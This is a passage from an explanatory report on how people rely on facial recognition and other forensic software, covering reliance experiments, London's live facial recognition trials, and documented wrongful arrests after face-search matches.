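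Before the second half, people rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves. The more their trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more the system tended to help them. People who thought the system was better than they were typically achieved 60 percent of the improvement available to them, compared with 22 percent for those who thought they were better. The two groups had been about equally accurate alone, so the second group had no good reason to overrule the system more often.

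With the system's help, people's average accuracy rose from 82.2 percent to 91.3 percent, still below the system's own 95 percent. The published averages imply that people overruled about 7 percent of its right answers and accepted about 44 percent of its wrong ones. At that rate of catching mistakes, they would have had to overrule no more than about 3 percent of its right answers to do as well as the system alone.

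Trust reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance, so more trust would not have solved the problem. Each person saw the system make two mistakes. On those two pairs, people who said they trusted the system averaged 1.06 correct answers, compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Both groups had averaged about 1.55 on the equivalent pairs without the system's advice. Trusting people did better overall mainly because the system was usually right.

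Of the 160 people, 37 were more accurate than the system, including 15 who judged every pair correctly. Another 37 matched its accuracy, but only eight of them accepted all its answers. Eight others in this group corrected both of its mistakes but overruled two of its right answers.

General overconfidence cannot explain why most people overruled the system too often. After the unaided half, they guessed that they had judged 64 percent of the pairs correctly, but the true figure was 82 percent. Someone who believes they are right 64 percent of the time has good reason to defer to a system that is right 95 percent of the time, yet most predicted that they would score below 95 percent even with its help. Perhaps people forget the system's overall accuracy when they look at a particular pair. A visible difference between two noses may seem more convincing than a statistic about other photographs.

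As with candidate lists, professional experience does not guarantee skill. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that passport officers did no better than the general public on a standard test. Carragher and Hancock report that individual officers' scores ranged from 57 to 95 percent. An officer at the top of that range could reasonably overrule a mediocre machine, but one at the bottom should rarely do so. Without feedback, officers are unlikely to learn where in that range they fall.

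### Losing faith after seeing a mistake

People may also stop relying on a machine because they have seen it fail, which Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's.

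The face-matching experiments offer little support for this explanation. If it were right, a machine that makes obvious mistakes should provoke more aversion than one whose mistakes are hard to spot. But people gained about 8 percentage points from the machine that failed on easy pairs and about 7 from the one that failed on hard pairs, a difference that was not significant. In the follow-up, 14 of the 30 people who had not trusted the system at first said afterwards it had helped them, while only 6 of the 130 who had trusted it said it had not.

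These experiments were not a strong test of algorithm aversion, however, because people did not learn which answers were right. An operator who judges three-quarters of pairs correctly alone will disagree with a nearly perfect machine on about a quarter of them, and will be wrong in almost all of those cases. Without feedback, the operator can easily mistake the machine's right answers for errors, and could therefore lose faith in it.

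### Fingerprint examiners and probabilities

Fingerprint examiners have professional reasons to resist statistical tools. They have traditionally reported that two prints did or did not come from the same finger, often with complete certainty. Some newer software instead calculates how strongly the similarity between two prints supports a match. In 2017 the US Army's crime laboratory adopted one such program, FRStat.

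*Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many* (Swofford, Cole and King, 2021) reports a 2018 survey of 301 examiners about reporting their findings as probabilities. Of the 247 who gave an example of their usual wording, 98 percent used a definite category such as "identification". Among examiners who reported this way, 58 percent thought a move towards probabilities was wrong for their profession, and 32 percent thought it was right.

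Their most common concern was how other people would use the results. Seventy-nine percent expected defence lawyers to exploit probabilities to create reasonable doubt, and the same share thought judges or jurors would not understand them. Forty-eight percent considered a probabilistic conclusion too weak. Some denied there was any uncertainty to report. One wrote that "Ident is ident", and that they would not call a match an identification unless they were 100 percent sure. The Mayfield case shows the danger of that view, because several examiners were certain of a wrong identification.

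Professional rules had encouraged examiners to present identifications as certain. From 1979 to 2010, the International Association for Identification, the largest professional body for fingerprint examiners, officially opposed testimony that an identification was "possible, probable, or likely". Members who gave it risked losing their certification. By 2018, only 15 percent of examiners in the survey said they feared this.

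Many examiners also lacked the training to use such a number, and 44 percent said they did not understand probabilities well enough to testify about them. Statistical software often reports a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observed similarity would be if the prints came from the same finger than if they came from different fingers. More examiners described this ratio incorrectly than correctly. Those who got it wrong typically treated it as the probability that the suspect left the print, much as an officer might read a similarity score of 93 as a 93 percent chance that the match is correct.

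Some examiners objected that the statistical models were not ready or left out relevant detail, and rejecting a tool that nobody has properly validated is reasonable, not under-reliance. The survey asked about reports and testimony, not whether examiners would change a conclusion because of a program's answer. Only about 18 percent of the people invited completed it, so their views may not represent the profession. But the answers suggest that a laboratory cannot assume its examiners will use a validated program just because it is available. Examiners who see the program's number as a threat to their testimony may ignore it even when it correctly indicates that a match is weak.

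### When the operator knows something the machine does not

Overruling an accurate machine can still be the right decision. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the formula, however good its record. Researchers now call such situations *broken-leg cases*.

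In most face-matching experiments, the person has no information that the machine lacks, because both see only the same two photographs. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues that identifies two sources of better teamwork, differences in the information each partner has and in what each can do. A police reviewer may differ from the software in both ways. The original photograph may show a scar that disappeared when the software shrank the face, or the reviewer may notice that the software has compared a reflection or a bystander's face instead of the suspect's.

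People also struggle with different faces than machines do. Carragher and Hancock compared people's accuracy on each pair with the network's similarity score. For same-person pairs, people tended to do better when the score was higher (correlation of 0.56). For different-person pairs, the relationship was much weaker (−0.27), so a high score did not necessarily mean people would confuse the faces. This suggests that people may be more useful for catching false matches than missed ones. But the network made no real mistakes on these photographs, so the result does not show how well people would catch them.

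But people also see exceptions where there are none. An apparent scar may be a shadow, and a wide-angle lens may make a nose look different. Campagner and colleagues' condition applies here too. If the machine performs better than the operators, they help only if they find real exceptions more often than they invent them. An operator who can name a specific fact that the software did not have has a much stronger case for overruling it than one who only feels that the faces look different.

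An alibi can justify dropping a suspect, but it does not change how alike two faces look. If a reviewer records the alibi as a difference between the faces, the police force will count a reasonable comparison as a software error and may trust the software less the next time it is right.

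## Live alerts that call for action within seconds

A live facial recognition system scans people in a street or shop and alerts an officer when one of them resembles someone on a list. The officer may have only seconds to compare the two faces, because the person is nearby and still walking. An analyst who searches a database after a crime, by contrast, can spend an hour on a comparison and return to it the next day.

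The image of each passer-by is a probe, and the gallery is a *watchlist* of people the police want to find. Almost none of the passers-by are on the list, but without a threshold the system would propose a match for every one of them.

The officer has one advantage over the analyst, which is being able to question the matched person directly. A wrong match can end with an apology a few minutes later if the officer uses the stop to test the match instead of assuming it is right.

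### From watchlist to identity check

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live facial recognition since 2016. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes how a deployment works. Police compile a watchlist of photographs of people they are looking for. Cameras film a "zone of recognition", and the software compares every face there with the watchlist and issues an alert if a similarity score passes the threshold. If a face doesn't trigger an alert, the software deletes its template and blurs it in the video.

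When an alert arrives, specially trained officers compare the two images and decide whether the match is plausible and whether to act on it. If they decide to act, officers on the street find the person and check their identity. In the Met's early trials, this usually meant asking for an identity document or, failing that, using a mobile fingerprint scanner. The identity check is the first step that uses evidence other than the two images.

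The time available to check an alert depends partly on where the officers stand. If they wait beside the camera, the person walks past them within a few seconds of the alert. Waiting further away gives their colleagues longer to compare the faces, but the person is more likely to disappear into the crowd.

### How officers handled alerts in the London trials

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) gives an unusually detailed account of what officers do with alerts. Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, studied six deployments between June 2018 and February 2019, with access to the control room, briefings and officers on the street, and analysed 42 alerts.

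| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the wrong person | 14 |
| Officers stopped the right person | 8 |

Officers judged 26 alerts credible. Identity checks confirmed eight of these and found 14 wrong, leaving four unresolved. Nobody checked the 16 alerts that officers rejected, so the exact over-reliance rate is unknown. Even if all 16 were wrong, officers accepted at least 14 of 30 wrong alerts, or 47 percent.

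Officers accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six were wrong. The first rejection came midway through the third deployment, when an officer noticed that the watchlist photograph showed a much older woman. Rejections then became more common. Briefings may have contributed to the early trust. At one, officers heard that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist, although they heard at every briefing that an alert did not confirm anyone's identity.

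Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Control-room officers sometimes radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding whether the faces matched, and each time, officers there tried to stop the person. At one deployment, the officers adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed about a match.

In the last two deployments, officers on the street also received alerts on handheld devices, which were meant to provide a second check. The devices also showed possible matches that scored below the threshold. Street officers often overruled the control room when it decided against a stop but never when it decided in favour of one, so the second check added stops without preventing any that resulted from false alerts. In one case, five plain-clothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street.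 The control room judged the match not credible, but only after they had stopped him.

Careful review would not always have given the right answer, because reviewers can also under-rely on a live alert. During one Soho deployment, an officer left the control van to stop a man while colleagues were still comparing the images. They had begun to conclude that the age difference ruled him out, but he was the wanted person. At Romford, street officers stopped another wanted person whom the control room had rejected.

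A higher threshold might have helped more than caution or speed. The software issued an alert for any score of 0.55 or more. In the four deployments for which Fussey and Murray list individual scores, a threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops, along with two of the eight right ones. The sample is small, and it is easy to choose a good threshold once the answers are known. But these results suggest that officers were using their few seconds to judge marginal matches that the system didn't need to send them.

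### What London's current figures leave out

The Met's results have changed a lot since then. In April 2026, the force reported in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that more than three million faces had passed its cameras in the previous year and that the system had produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The Met now typically uses a threshold of 0.64, although scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable.

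The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports an earlier annual count, from September 2024 to September 2025, when the Met made 962 arrests after alerts and recorded ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

The Met described this as a false alert rate of 0.0003 percent of all faces scanned. The share of alerts that are wrong matters more to an officer looking at one, and estimating it requires the number of people the system flagged. Garbett (2026) reports in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that in 2025 the police arrested 1,130 people after alerts and stopped another 925 without taking further action. Garbett is a Green Party politician who wants the Met to stop using the technology.

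The 925 were not all false alerts, because the watchlist includes people under court orders, such as sex offenders, whom officers may identify correctly and find to be complying with them. If the Met's 12 false alerts cover the same year, there was about one for every 170 people stopped, or 0.6 percent. That is about 2,000 times the Met's headline rate but far lower than in the trials, when 14 of 22 stops were wrong.

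The published totals are weak evidence of how well officers judge alerts. In the annual count, officers stopped six of the ten people the system wrongly flagged. That would be an over-reliance rate of 60 percent only if every stop meant that the officer believed the match, and an officer may stop someone to settle a doubt. Ten cases are also too few for a reliable estimate. The totals do not show how many correct alerts officers dismissed or how many wanted people passed the cameras without triggering an alert. Police do not have to record stopping and speaking to someone, and the Met has refused to tell Garbett how many officers its deployments use.

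Eight of the ten people were Black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But if everyone who passed the cameras were equally likely to trigger a false alert, this imbalance would be unlikely unless about half the passers-by were Black. The software may not be the only cause. Most false matches involve two people from the same group, so a watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by.

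As in a database search, the share of alerts that are right also depends on how many wanted people there are to find. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests among more than 470,000 people who passed fixed cameras in Croydon. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police scanned over 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. An officer should therefore trust an alert less in a place where few wanted people go. The Met's next site is Oxford Street, with permanent cameras planned from December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

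### A stop that continued despite doubts

In February 2024, the Met's system flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station. The man on the watchlist was his brother, so their faces may well have been very similar. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the wanted man, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Garbett reports that they held him for 30 minutes and let him go after he showed them a photograph of his passport.

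The officers noticed that something was wrong when they compared the faces. The main problem was that they still relied on the alert despite their doubts. Once they had stopped Thompson, he had to disprove the match, and their doubts did little to help him. Thompson later received a settlement. In 2026 the High Court rejected a challenge to the policy that the Met had since adopted, but it did not rule on how officers should weigh an alert.

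### Staff told to act on every alert

Shops also use live face recognition, often with less training and weaker safeguards. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used the technology between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The agency alleged that Rite Aid kept telling staff to act on alerts even though it had no reasonable basis to believe that any given alert was likely to be accurate.

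Staff followed customers around the shops, searched them, ordered them to leave, called the police and publicly accused them of wrongdoing, according to the complaint, as quoted by SecurityInfoWatch. *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a summary of the case by the law firm Manatt, describes an employee who stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another shop, the system matched a Black woman to a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before realising the mistake.

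The customer did not closely resemble the person in the photograph, so anyone who compared the two before acting would have rejected the match. Better training in face comparison would have added little. Staff needed permission to disregard an alert and a reason to look before acting, but Rite Aid required them to "enforce" alerts, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*.

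The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid did not track how often false alerts happened, although employees recorded thousands of them. The company later adopted software that let staff report a "bad match" and required them to do so, but did not make sure that they did. Over one period, the system issued more than 1,000 alerts for the same person, nearly 5 percent of the total. Counting the alerts would have quickly revealed this fault. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

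### A number plate that nobody read

Number-plate readers also produce live alerts, but checking them should be much easier. An officer only has to compare a few letters and digits, rather than judge whether two faces are alike. Officers can still skip the check, as they did in a 2009 San Francisco stop that the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014).

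A camera on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate, reading a 3 as a 7, and reported her car as stolen. San Francisco police trained officers to read the plate themselves and then confirm that the number belonged to a wanted vehicle before making a stop. It was dark and the camera's picture was illegible, but an officer in the camera car radioed the number to a dispatcher anyway. The dispatcher confirmed that the number belonged to a stolen vehicle, but that vehicle was a grey GMC truck and Green was driving a Lexus.

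Another officer then pulled up behind Green and stopped her without reading the whole plate. Police ordered her out at gunpoint and handcuffed her. They had skipped the first check, which was to look at the plate. The second check could not make up for this, because the dispatcher was given the machine's wrong number and could only confirm that it was on the list. The mismatch between a truck and a Lexus was another warning. Each officer could also assume that the other had checked, a risk wherever one person receives an alert and another acts on it.

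### Face matching on an immigration officer's phone

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page distinguishes live alerts from "operator initiated" searches, in which an officer decides to photograph someone. US immigration officers make this second kind of search with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a face and searches government records for a match. The news site 404 Media revealed in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had given the app to its officers. The officer chooses whom to scan, but then faces much the same problem as with a live alert, because the person is standing there and the officer wants an answer.

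Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials regarded an apparent match from the app as a definitive determination of someone's immigration status. According to Thompson, they said an officer could disregard evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. This is a political opponent's account of what officials said, so it is weaker evidence than a written instruction.

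If the account is accurate, the policy prevents officers from matching their trust in the app to its reliability. A birth certificate can reveal a false match because it does not depend on the face search, so letting officers ignore it removes one of the few ways to discover the error. In January 2026, 404 Media reported an official's testimony that the app had returned two different names, both wrong, in two scans of the same detained woman.

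### Too little time and too few errors

In the experiments described earlier, time limits moved both pathologists and people matching faces towards the machine's answer. A live system alerts officers only to possible matches, so an officer in a hurry who relies more on it will always accept more false alerts. In one of the London trials, for example, the radio and tablets had failed, so an officer ran after a flagged man and stopped him, but he was the wrong person. Others who later reviewed the images with more time found important differences between the two faces.

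People also tend to miss things they seldom encounter, a problem that more time would not solve. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Papesh and Goldinger found a similar effect with faces in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (2014). People missed a larger share of the different-person pairs when these made up 10 percent of all pairs than when they made up half. The effect persisted when people could correct their answers, had to state how certain they were, or could take a second look. Bindemann and colleagues had found no such effect in 2010, but they used photographs taken on the same day, which are easier to compare. Photographs on a police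 watchlist are often years old.

These findings matter more as the software improves. Officers in the London trials saw so many false alerts that they learned to reject some. At the Met's recent rate, an officer who worked one deployment a week would see a false alert two or three times a year and have good reason to expect the next alert to be right. Officers who caught half of the false alerts would still lower overall accuracy if they wrongly rejected more than about one in 340 correct alerts.

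Officers can settle most doubts about an alert with a brief, polite identity check, without first deciding whether to believe it. But the check protects people only if officers remain willing to conclude that the machine was wrong, which is hard when it is almost never wrong. During one ten-hour trial, officers received a single alert after a long period of boredom. They judged the match credible, but it was wrong. Fussey and Murray suggest measuring whether officers judge alerts less accurately after long quiet periods. A police force could do this by mixing test alerts into officers' work, as in the blind proficiency tests for fingerprint examiners.

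## How a face match becomes an arrest

Officers can often correct a wrong alert from live facial recognition on the spot. When a wrong match comes from a search after a crime, the person matched may not find out for months, and by then a detective, a witness, a prosecutor and a judge may all have relied on it.

The process usually starts when a detective takes an image of the culprit from surveillance footage. An analyst, often at another agency, uses it to search a gallery of photographs, chooses a candidate and sends back a name. The detective may show a witness the candidate's photograph in a line-up, then apply for an arrest warrant. Information that could reveal a mistake can be lost at every step.

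| Step | What people may not learn | A check that could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and editing the probe | Where the image came from, how poor it was and what anyone changed | Compare the probe with the original footage |
| Searching the gallery | How many photographs the software compared | See whether the candidate's other photographs also rank highly |
| Choosing a candidate | Who else was on the list and how the candidate differs from the culprit | Ask a second analyst who does not know the first one's choice |
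| Reporting to the detective | That the name is only one possible lead | Send the probe, the full list and any doubts along with the name |
| Showing a witness a line-up | That the software chose the candidate for looking like the culprit | Find other evidence before holding a line-up |
| Applying for a warrant | That a face search produced the suspect, and what points to someone else | Tell the judge both |
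| Making the arrest | What the suspect could have explained | Find out where the suspect was at the time of the crime |

### Searches that start with the wrong image

Police can make the first mistake before the software runs, by choosing to search with a poor image. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a case in St Louis where detectives had only a blurred video frame of a man who had beaten a security guard. A hood and surgical mask hid part of his face. They ran the search even though the system's manual called for a high-quality image. The software returned several people, including Christopher Gatlin, whom they later arrested. Sharpening such an image cannot recover the hidden features, and it may add some that the culprit does not have.

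A clear image can also show the wrong person. In Miami, a bank investigator looking into a fraudulent $36,000 cheque gave police footage of Jason Vernau, who had cashed a legitimate $1,500 cheque at the same branch that day. The software correctly identified Vernau as the man in the footage, and he spent three days in jail for a fraud he had not committed. Police could have caught the mistake by comparing the time on the footage with the time of the fraud.

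Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent much longer in jail after police misunderstood which image had produced a match. In spring 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the card's photograph through their own face recognition software, which matched it to Lipps, and shared the result with Fargo police. Fargo's police chief later said that the city's detectives had "assumed wrongly" that the search had also used surveillance photographs, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026).

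The photograph on a fake card may not show the person using it. If the forger had copied a picture of Lipps, the software correctly identified her in the photograph, but the police still arrested the wrong woman. Someone needed to compare the card's photograph with a frame from the bank's video to check whether they showed the same person.

US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She went free on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Her long detention had causes besides the match. Lipps's complaint, described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), attributes part of the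 delay to alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. FindLaw also points to her attempt to contest extradition.

Lipps sued Fargo and one of its detectives in September 2026. She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not look like the woman in the footage, and that he failed to disclose that the search had used the fake card. Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later the chief acknowledged errors but did not apologise to Lipps because the investigation was still open. He has pointed out that prosecutors asked for the warrant and a judge agreed there was probable cause.

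West Fargo police had the same match but treated it as a lead, and they charged nobody in their own case because they did not have enough evidence. Fargo detectives treated the match as an identification. Fargo police responded with a temporary order that requires commanders to approve and track every search and bars staff from using other departments' systems, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). The approval rule could help if commanders ask where each probe image came from. The ban does less, because detectives could misunderstand a result from a state database just as easily.

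### How a tentative match becomes a named suspect

After the software produces a list of candidates, an analyst has to choose from it. The Michigan examiner who chose Robert Williams's expired licence photograph explained the decision in a 2023 deposition: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips." But the software had selected every candidate because they resembled the thief, so the examiner was bound to find resemblances. Differences are more useful, because an analyst can rule someone out on a single difference that lighting, ageing or camera angle cannot explain.

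Michigan State Police told The Washington Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. Those investigators know less about the search than the examiner does, and what they receive may make the match seem stronger than it was. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in the Dillon lawsuit, gives an example. In 2015 an analyst in Jacksonville, Florida, sent officers a photograph of Willie Lynch with his criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit in a drug sale, although the software had given the match a low score. Lynch has maintained that the match was false, but he could not get the records he needed to challenge it.

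Some detectives in the Kimberlee Williams case may not have known that a face search was involved. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a security-camera image to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name and photograph of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

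According to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Williams, the bank investigator told police in the first county that she had been identified "using facial recognition software", but not who had run the search or how. They say that when her name was passed to the other two counties, police there heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's investigation.

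One search by an unknown person had now made her a suspect in three counties. A detective in the second or third county could easily think that colleagues had found their own evidence against her. If that detective did not know a face search had been run, knowing how often such searches fail would not have helped.

According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. They did not check whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although her social media posts placed her in Oklahoma, and they did not investigate an unfamiliar name on one of the fraudulent cheques. In June 2021, guards at a military base found the warrants during a routine identity check and detained Williams. She spent six months in jail before the last charges were dropped. If her lawyers' account is right, a detective could have discovered that the evidence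 was weak by asking the bank who had recognised Williams and how.

### Why a witness adds little after a face search

Police often test a match by showing a witness a line-up. In the United States this usually consists of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of *fillers*, people the police know to be innocent. In a fair line-up, a witness should be no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any one filler. An innocent suspect would therefore be picked only occasionally, which makes a pick of the suspect useful evidence.

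A face search undermines this reasoning. The software finds someone who looks like the culprit, and police then choose fillers who look like that person. The fillers therefore tend to resemble the culprit less than the suspect does, even if the suspect is innocent. A witness who remembers the culprit well may pick the suspect because of the same resemblance that produced the match. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told the Post.

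In the line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues, people picked the man they had studied 55 percent of the time when he was in the line-up. When he was absent, they picked the look-alike from the smallest gallery 8 percent of the time and the one from the largest gallery 20 percent of the time. These rates imply that a pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by about 6.7 if an innocent suspect would be a poor look-alike, but only by about 2.7 if an innocent suspect would be a close one.

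In the earlier example of a search through one million entries, a candidate had a 31 percent chance of being the culprit. If a witness then picked that candidate, the larger multiplier would raise the chance to 75 percent and the smaller one to only 55 percent. These figures are rough because the line-ups with the culprit and those with the closest look-alikes were shown to different participants and used partly different faces. Real police galleries can be thousands of times larger than the largest one in the experiment, so the true multiplier may be lower still. If a look-alike were so similar that witnesses picked him as often as the culprit, a pick would leave the chance at 31 percent.

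A detective could not easily have spotted the problem from the participants' behaviour. They picked someone in 62.5 percent of line-ups with a look-alike from the largest gallery, which was close to the 69.6 percent when the real man was present and well above the 40 to 43 percent for the smaller galleries. When they picked someone, their average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 for the largest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 5.8 for the smallest. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make people more confident in wrong picks, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the increase in wrong picks, because confidence was reliably higher for the largest gallery only when compared with the middle one. Confidence was higher, at 7.5, when the real man was in the line-up.

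A line-up pick is even weaker evidence when the person making it did not see the crime. Garvie (2023) reports that Detroit detectives asked someone who had not witnessed the theft to watch the video and then choose from a line-up that included Robert Williams. That person knew the thief only from the video, so the line-up merely repeated the face comparison with an untrained person working from memory. Garvie also describes a sock theft case in which New York detectives texted a witness the "possible match".

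Police can also steer a witness who was there. The security guard in the St Louis case had a brain injury from the attack and told detectives he remembered very little. Body-camera footage shows he first put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective kept asking him to think about the attacker's appearance and to picture two of the men in a stocking cap. The guard then chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In 2024 a judge ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges.

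An officer who did not know which photograph showed the suspect could have run a fairer line-up, but Gatlin would still have resembled the attacker, however well it was run. Argueta and colleagues cite guidelines from psychologists that address this problem by requiring evidence against a person before police put them in a line-up. If a face search is the only reason for suspicion, the detective needs to look for evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as phone records or a link to the stolen property, before holding a line-up.

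### What the judge did not see in the Dillon case

On 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The Jacksonville sheriff's office searched for him in a statewide face recognition system that had held more than 38.5 million images the year before. One result, with a similarity score of 93 percent, was Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up. A Jacksonville Beach officer applied for a warrant in July 2024, and police arrested Dillon at his home the next month.

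In their amended complaint, Dillon's lawyers allege that the officer left several facts out of the application. The surveillance image was poor, Dillon had denied the crime, and he had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked. A search of number-plate records showed no sign of his vehicles in the area on the days around the incident. The lawyers also say the employee had not seen the crime.

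The number-plate search was only modest evidence in Dillon's favour, because he could have travelled in another car or missed the cameras. But if the complaint is right, the officer gave full weight to the face match and none to the number-plate search, though both were automated.

The most damaging omission was the employee's claim, known to police, that the suspect was a regular customer. The person identified lived 300 miles away, a five-hour trip, and so was unlikely to be a regular at that McDonald's. If the employee was right, the identification was almost certainly wrong. A judge who knew about the pick but not these facts could not have seen the contradiction.

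Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors dropped the case after he sent them text messages showing that he had spent the day of the crime at work, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. An officer could have asked for those messages before the arrest.

No one disputes the arrest or the dropped charges, but what the officer knew and why he left it out remain allegations. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff's office both declined to comment for ABC News's *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026). The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the search system, said its training makes clear that results are "never 'matches'". It also said the officer was wrong to find probable cause from the search alone. Jacksonville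 Beach's policy also treated results as leads. The officer could reply that he also had a witness, but the strength of that argument depends on how much weight a witness's identification deserves after a face search.

### An officer's own comparison

In Britain, Thames Valley Police searched the national collection of custody photographs for the suspect in a Milton Keynes burglary. The collection holds 19 million images, according to Eastern Eye, and handles 25,000 searches a month. The search returned a photograph of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer whose home was in Southampton, about 100 miles from the burglary. Although no witness had picked him out, Hampshire officers arrested him at Thames Valley's request on 8 January 2026, and he spent nearly ten hours in custody, Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

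Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but said the arrest was based on investigating officers' "own visual assessment" after the search, according to the BBC report *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*. The force denied racial profiling. But Liberty Investigates reports in *The rise of facial recognition policing* that the force accepted, in a letter to Choudhury, that biased software might have led to his arrest. Both explanations could be true, because the software may have proposed the wrong man and the officers may then have accepted the match.

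The software was known to produce more false matches for some groups. Choudhury's solicitor, Iain Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that tests published in December 2025 found a false positive rate of 5.3 percent for Asian men and zero for white men. He adds that Choudhury's photograph was more than four years old, and that police held it only because they had wrongly arrested him once before.

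Experiments with labelled pairs of faces suggest that a visual assessment made after a search is a weak safeguard, because the officer already knows the software's result. The officers who came to interview Choudhury saw him in person, unlike those who made the visual assessment. He says they told him before the interview that they knew he was not the suspect. The arresting officers might have noticed this ten hours earlier if they had brought the burglar's picture and compared it with Choudhury at the door.

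### How often police arrest on a match alone

The Washington Post investigated whether these cases were exceptional. It identified 75 US police departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the other 23 departments, 15 (in 12 states) had arrested people with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules. Police described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match" in one report, and wrote in another that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief.

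The finding is strong evidence that the practice is widespread. But a department counted among the 15 if it had made even one such arrest, so the finding doesn't show what share of arrests after a match lacked other evidence. The 23 departments were also not a random sample, and those that keep detailed records and share them may be more careful than the rest. A match can be right without supporting evidence, and many of these probably were.

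Some departments told the Post that officers could judge for themselves whether two photographs showed the same person. In Florence, Kentucky, police had arrested people in four cases without other evidence, and the local prosecutor said officers should be allowed to use "common sense". In November 2026 a federal judge let a wrongful-arrest suit against a Florence detective proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

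### Why the published counts differ

Nobody keeps an official count of wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States. Published totals range from eight to fifteen, mostly because they were compiled at different times and use different definitions.

| Source | Date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | January 2025 | 8 | All wrongful arrests then known, including Vernau's |
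| *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) | April 2026 | 10 | Cases on the ACLU's list up to the end of 2024 |
| Yu and Wessler | April 2026 | 14 | Arrests after an incorrect face match |
| Argueta and colleagues | July 2026 | 9 | Only cases in which a witness wrongly identified the suspect |
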